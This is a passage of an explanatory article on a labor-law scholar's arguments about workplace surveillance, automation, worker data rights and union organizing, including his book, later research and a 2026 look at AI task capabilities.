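The figures were good evidence that mass automation had not begun, but they did not rule it out later. Rogers recognized that companies might be slow to install new technology, but he thought the limits of the technology were a likelier explanation. Machine learning systems needed huge amounts of data and computing power, failed in unfamiliar situations and had no common sense. One of Uber's self-driving cars had killed a pedestrian in 2018 after misidentifying her. He concluded that machine learning was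 not a path to human-level AI, but he was judging systems that later ones have far surpassed.

### Giving workers a say

Rogers did not expect mass unemployment, so he did not see it as an urgent reason for a basic income. He also doubted that a basic income would do much to reduce employers' power, which rests on many legal rules besides workers' need for a paycheck. He opposed taxing robots to slow automation because machines could take over dull work and make higher wages possible.

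Rogers preferred higher minimum wages and a broader definition of employment. If a company monitored people's work or helped schedule it, for example, a court could presume that it employed them. Companies would also have to share their data on workers' performance, which regulators could use to find unpaid hours or discrimination.

Above all, Rogers wanted workers to have a voice in choosing the technology. Warehouse workers might accept closer monitoring for higher pay, or reject a system that would let the company outsource their jobs. He suggested requiring unionized companies to bargain over most or all technological changes and giving other workers some right to be consulted. This goes further than his proposal in the blog post *The Law and Political Economy of the "Future of Work"*. There he assessed the existing rule, which requires bargaining over the effects of new technology but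 not over the decision to adopt it. He called the rule a "sensible first cut" and proposed extending it to all workers.

The broader right carries a greater risk that workers will block useful technology and leave their employer behind its competitors. Rogers conceded this, and also that nobody can always tell in advance whether a technology will help or harm workers. His answer was to make collective representation normal across the economy, so that a company that bargained over its scanners would mostly compete with others that had to do the same.

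## Georgetown, the book and views on AI since 2021

Rogers joined Georgetown Law as an associate professor in the summer of 2021, after visiting posts in St. Louis and Florence. By March 2024, the commentary website Project Syndicate gave his title as Professor of Law. When Georgetown Law announced his appointment, he praised the students and said that building a fairer economy was a concern of Catholic social thought as well as of labor studies. He felt that Georgetown, a Jesuit university, took such questions "quite seriously". He is also a co-author, with Marion Crain, Pauline Kim and Michael Selmi, of the law school textbook *Work Law: Cases and Materials*, whose fifth edition came out in 2025.

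MIT Press published Rogers's first book, *Data and Democracy at Work*, in March 2023 and made it free to download. In the 2020 article, he had explained how the law lets employers choose technology that increases their power over workers. In the book he also explains why so many employers want such technology, starting with the growth of the service economy.

### Why service companies watch their workers

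Rogers set out the argument in *Workplace Data Is a Tool of Class Warfare*, a Boston Review essay he adapted from the book. Oil shocks and foreign competition hurt American companies' profits in the 1970s, and manufacturing shrank. The largest employers are now in retail, food service, logistics, hospitality and health care. Many of them can't raise output per worker much because they sell human labor or attention. Unlike a factory that can buy a faster press, a nursing home can't bathe twice as many residents an hour without giving worse care. These employers therefore have a strong reason to hold down wages.

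In a book review for the *Yale Law Journal*, Rogers argued that postwar labor law treated employment as a social relationship that employers and the working class shaped together, at least for relatively privileged industrial workers. Later law, he argued, treated it more as a contract between two equal individuals. In his account, this change helped make nursing homes and home care profitable, and so helped create the low-wage service workforce that he calls the new working class.

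This explanation fits a nursing home better than Walmart or Amazon, Rogers's best-known examples. He acknowledges that Walmart grew by using inventory and shipping data to run its stores more efficiently, and that Amazon built on Walmart's model. Both companies had productivity gains to share with workers but still pressed hard on labor costs. So slow productivity growth can't be the whole reason, and the employers' legal freedom that he stressed in 2020 probably explains more.

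Rogers calls the first use of data in these companies "digital Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, the engineer who promoted "scientific management" in the early twentieth century. Taylor's followers studied how people did a job, broke it into steps and dictated the pace. In the digital version, a company captures workers' know-how as data and uses it to direct them. Craft workers knew that engineers were trying to copy their skills, and some refused to work while a supervisor was present. Uber drivers can't do the same because the app records every trip. Rogers had already described how Uber's navigation devalues a driver's knowledge of the streets. In the essay he adds that Uber claims legal rights in what it has learned from drivers and leases it back to them.

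Rogers describes an Amazon picker who works in a space the size of a phone booth, often unable to make eye contact with anyone. Cameras follow the picker's movements, and a large digital stopwatch times each task to the second. The arrangement speeds up the work and leaves the picker with nobody to talk to.

### Privacy as a condition of organizing

Rogers is more interested in the privacy that workers need as a group than in protecting one person against intrusion, which is how lawyers usually think of privacy. A union drive begins with conversations in which workers find out who is unhappy, who can be trusted and what the others would risk. These conversations build what Rogers calls "associational power", the strength that workers gain by acting together, but few workers will start one if a manager might be listening.

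In September 2020 a reporter found that Amazon was trying to hire two intelligence analysts whose work would include detecting "labor organizing threats". Three months earlier, Facebook executives had given an internal presentation on a workplace chat product. It let administrators remove posts on chosen topics, and the suggested terms to block included "unionize". Rogers thinks practices like these probably violate the law, but they are hard to detect and the National Labor Relations Board has few resources. He presents other methods only as possibilities, such as hiring software that screens out likely activists and speech recognition that picks up nearly everything said in a workplace.

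Later research describes a broader problem. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified the digital tactics employers use against unions, which include keeping workers apart, identifying union supporters in order to push them out, and using large data sets to predict where workers will organize. In *Who's Got the Power* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC likewise writes that many employers respond to organizing with surveillance and algorithmic management.

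It is less clear how well these tactics work. Rogers reports that monitoring backfired at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, where workers unionized in 2022 partly because they were frustrated that their productivity was constantly tracked. Monitoring gives workers a shared grievance but also makes that grievance riskier to discuss. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether workers have somewhere to talk.

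Data also affects the boundaries between companies. Rogers had argued earlier that cheap monitoring encourages fissuring. In the book he links fissuring to consolidation, because the same data lets one large company control many small ones. Amazon's contracts with outside delivery companies, for example, require them to hand over data on drivers' location, speed and movements. Workers and the National Labor Relations Board have alleged that McDonald's uses sales terminals and other devices to track labor costs and set schedules at its franchisees' restaurants. A delivery driver is in a similar position to the subcontracted janitor, except that the company at the top can watch the work as it happens.

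### Votes, vetoes and online pickets

Rogers wants economic democracy, his term for a system that gives workers and citizens real rights to take part in the major decisions that affect them. He supports the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, the labor movement's main bill, which would simplify union certification, strengthen remedies against employers and expand the right to strike. His book goes much further than the bill. Christine Wolf, who reviewed the book for the journal *Information & Culture*, describes its speculative account of a future in which unions are normal again.

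| Proposal | The rule now | The change |
|---|---|---|
| Regular union votes | Workers who want a union usually have to campaign for an election | Workers vote on unionization every year |
| Consent to monitoring | A non-union employer can install monitoring technology freely, and a unionized one must bargain but need not agree | Workers have to sign off first |
| Virtual picket line | Pickets stand outside a building that online customers never visit | A union notifies customers of its grievances on the employer's website |
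| Merged unions | Workers often bargain with one employer at a time | Unions in the same sector combine, so that workers at many franchises can act together |
| Data trusts or cooperatives | The employer controls workplace data | A body under more democratic control oversees the data |

Requiring workers' consent would change the most, since managers in the warehouse example could not turn on the scanners until the pickers agreed. A yearly vote would spare workers the effort of forcing an election, but it would also give employers a reason to campaign against the union every year.

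OnLabor's *A Path Forward for Amazon Workers* explains how an online picket could work. A shopper who opened Amazon's home page during a dispute would see the picket line and have to decide whether to cross it before buying anything. The article argues that labor law already requires Amazon to allow this, whereas Rogers presents it as a right that Congress or the Board could create. He would also let workers use a company's app to reach one another, which would matter most to Uber drivers because they have no break room to meet in.

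### When to ban and when to bargain

In 2018 Rogers preferred to give workers a say over monitoring rather than sharply restrict the data. By 2023 he wanted both. He would ban technology that exists mainly to dominate people, and he cites proposals from the Berkeley Labor Center to prohibit workplace use of facial recognition and of software that tries to read workers' emotions. Such bans have precedents. Many states forbid employers to demand social media passwords, and federal law restricts employers' use of genetic data. He also suggests that lawmakers may need to consider banning some monitoring of people as they work, a practice employers have long taken for granted.

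Rogers thinks bargaining may be better than legislation where a technology could raise productivity. Fast-food workers might welcome tablets that take customers' orders if the company shared the savings through higher pay or a slower pace. A ban would prevent that gain, and a statute could not easily set the right terms for every restaurant. Bargaining would also force employers to explain their systems. Amazon warehouse workers and Uber drivers have reported being disciplined for missing standards they didn't know existed.

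Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) gives evidence that unions can do this. It describes a long history of contracts that limit invasive technology or require the employer to notify or consult workers before using it. But most American workers have no union, and bargaining can't protect the conversations they need to have to form one. Rogers's account of organizing therefore implies that some limits on surveillance have to come before the union.

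Supporters of statutory data rights can build on that point. In *Data Rights for Workers*, Kim and Leavitt (2026) find that lawmakers have left workers out of nearly all recent data protection laws, largely because those laws grew from a theory of privacy designed for consumers. Like Rogers, with whom Pauline Kim co-wrote a casebook, they want workers to take part in decisions about technology. But they argue that traditional labor law is not enough because it leaves companies largely free to collect and exploit workers' data, and they want the law to recognize workers' collective interest in that data.

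Workers seem to want such rights too. For *What Do Workers Want* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology had 186 workers discuss proposals on monitoring and data in small groups and question a balanced panel of experts. The 170 who completed the final survey strongly supported new rights, though that doesn't mean they would choose a statute over a union if they could have only one.

Veena Dubal, a law professor who studied European data laws and platform workers' lawsuits under them, found that individual rights to transparency and consent aren't enough, because a worker is subordinate to the company in a way that a consumer is not. This supports Rogers's preference for collective rights. Her other criticism applies to his proposal that companies share data so that regulators can find violations such as unpaid hours. Dubal argues that algorithmic management often creates new harms,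 which a search for familiar kinds of violations may miss.

Data & Society's *The “Privacy” Trap* raises the related problem that newer techniques let companies make predictions about workers without using anyone's personal data. A retailer might, for instance, work out which of its stores were likely to unionize without looking at data on any named employee. A law that protected only personal data would not prevent this.

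Discrimination is harder to leave to bargaining. Rogers calls it a critical issue but thinks debates about workplace technology have concentrated on discrimination and automation at the expense of class power. If hiring software wrongly rejects older applicants, they have no vote in the company's union and no part in its negotiations, because they don't work there. A majority of current employees might also accept a system that treats a minority of them badly. Worker voice can't replace anti-discrimination law, which gives each person a claim that doesn't depend on coworkers' support.

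Wolf shares Rogers's goals and finds his history accessible to newcomers. Her main criticism is that he doesn't show how to reach the future he imagines. She recommends reading the book alongside accounts of recent strikes and other practical efforts.

### What the baristas knew

For *Brewing Solidarity* (2025), Rogers and his research assistants interviewed leaders of the campaign to unionize coffee shops in 2023 and 2024. Almost ten thousand baristas had unionized since 2022. They had won more than 85 percent of their elections against Starbucks, the main company involved, although scholars and union officials had argued for decades that the government's secret-ballot elections were futile for labor.

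The campaign also differed from the ones Rogers had worked on as an organizer. Baristas designed and ran it themselves instead of relying on union staff, a model known as worker-to-worker organizing, and they gave younger and LGBTQ+ workers a central place in it. The leaders told the interviewers that they had studied the main rules of labor law before they began, learned more as they went, and used their rights at work without much help from lawyers or professional organizers. Rogers concludes that this self-education was critical to their success. The leaders also felt that the law did too little to protect them from retaliation, a complaint similar to the one that had sent Rogers to law school.

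Interviews with leaders are better for learning how a campaign worked than why it won, since people who led failed campaigns may have studied the law just as carefully. Baristas are also unusual. WHYY's *The barista uprising* describes them as left-leaning, educated and working close together all day. They had a chance to get to know their coworkers, which the Amazon picker lacks, so their success doesn't show that legal knowledge would be enough in a closely monitored warehouse. And when workers win a union election, the company is only required to bargain with them.

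Rogers's other article that year, *Class Relations and the Law*, is more theoretical. According to Georgetown Law's listing, it offers a model of class relations and law and an agenda for research on them.

### The automation argument in 2026

Rogers mentions "the new crop of chatbots" once in the 2023 essay, grouping them with automated warehouses as things people find both fascinating and terrifying. He warns that such awe can make technology seem too complex for democratic control. In 2024 he contributed to Project Syndicate's *Technology and Organized Labor*, a forum on whether new technology would revive the labor movement or give employers more power. The forum followed a year of large strikes, when unions worried about how employers might use AI.

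In 2020 he argued that a wave of automation was not coming, partly because of the limits of machine learning, which he did not consider a path to human-level AI. That judgment has held up poorly for work done on a computer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the best model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour with a 50% success rate, and that this task length had been doubling about every seven months.

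METR's tasks are largely software work, so they are far more relevant to programmers than to cooks or cleaners. In *Workplace Data and Workplace Democracy*, Rogers (2022) described a class divide in technology during the pandemic. Professionals used it to work from home, while low-wage workers who had to work in person received orders, and sometimes discipline, from apps and tablets. AI has since become good at much of the work those professionals were doing at home.

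Bank tellers are a better test for service jobs. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank, the number of US tellers rose from about 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, even as machines took over routine cash handling. Tellers moved into sales and more personal service. Then banking apps reduced the need for branches, and by 2024 there were about 347,400 full-time tellers. Rogers was right that companies often automate tasks and keep the job, but the tellers' experience suggests that job losses can still follow, so a slow start offers limited reassurance.

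METR's results and the figures on bank tellers don't cover cleaning, cooking or home care, the in-person work that Rogers thought machines handled badly. His 2020 argument has not had a comparable test for those jobs. The evidence on monitoring is more directly relevant to low-wage work. A survey that Equitable Growth describes found that workers under more intense automated monitoring were more likely to report anxiety, injuries and pressure to work faster than was healthy or safe. Some of that link may exist because dangerous, fast-paced workplaces also monitor people most.
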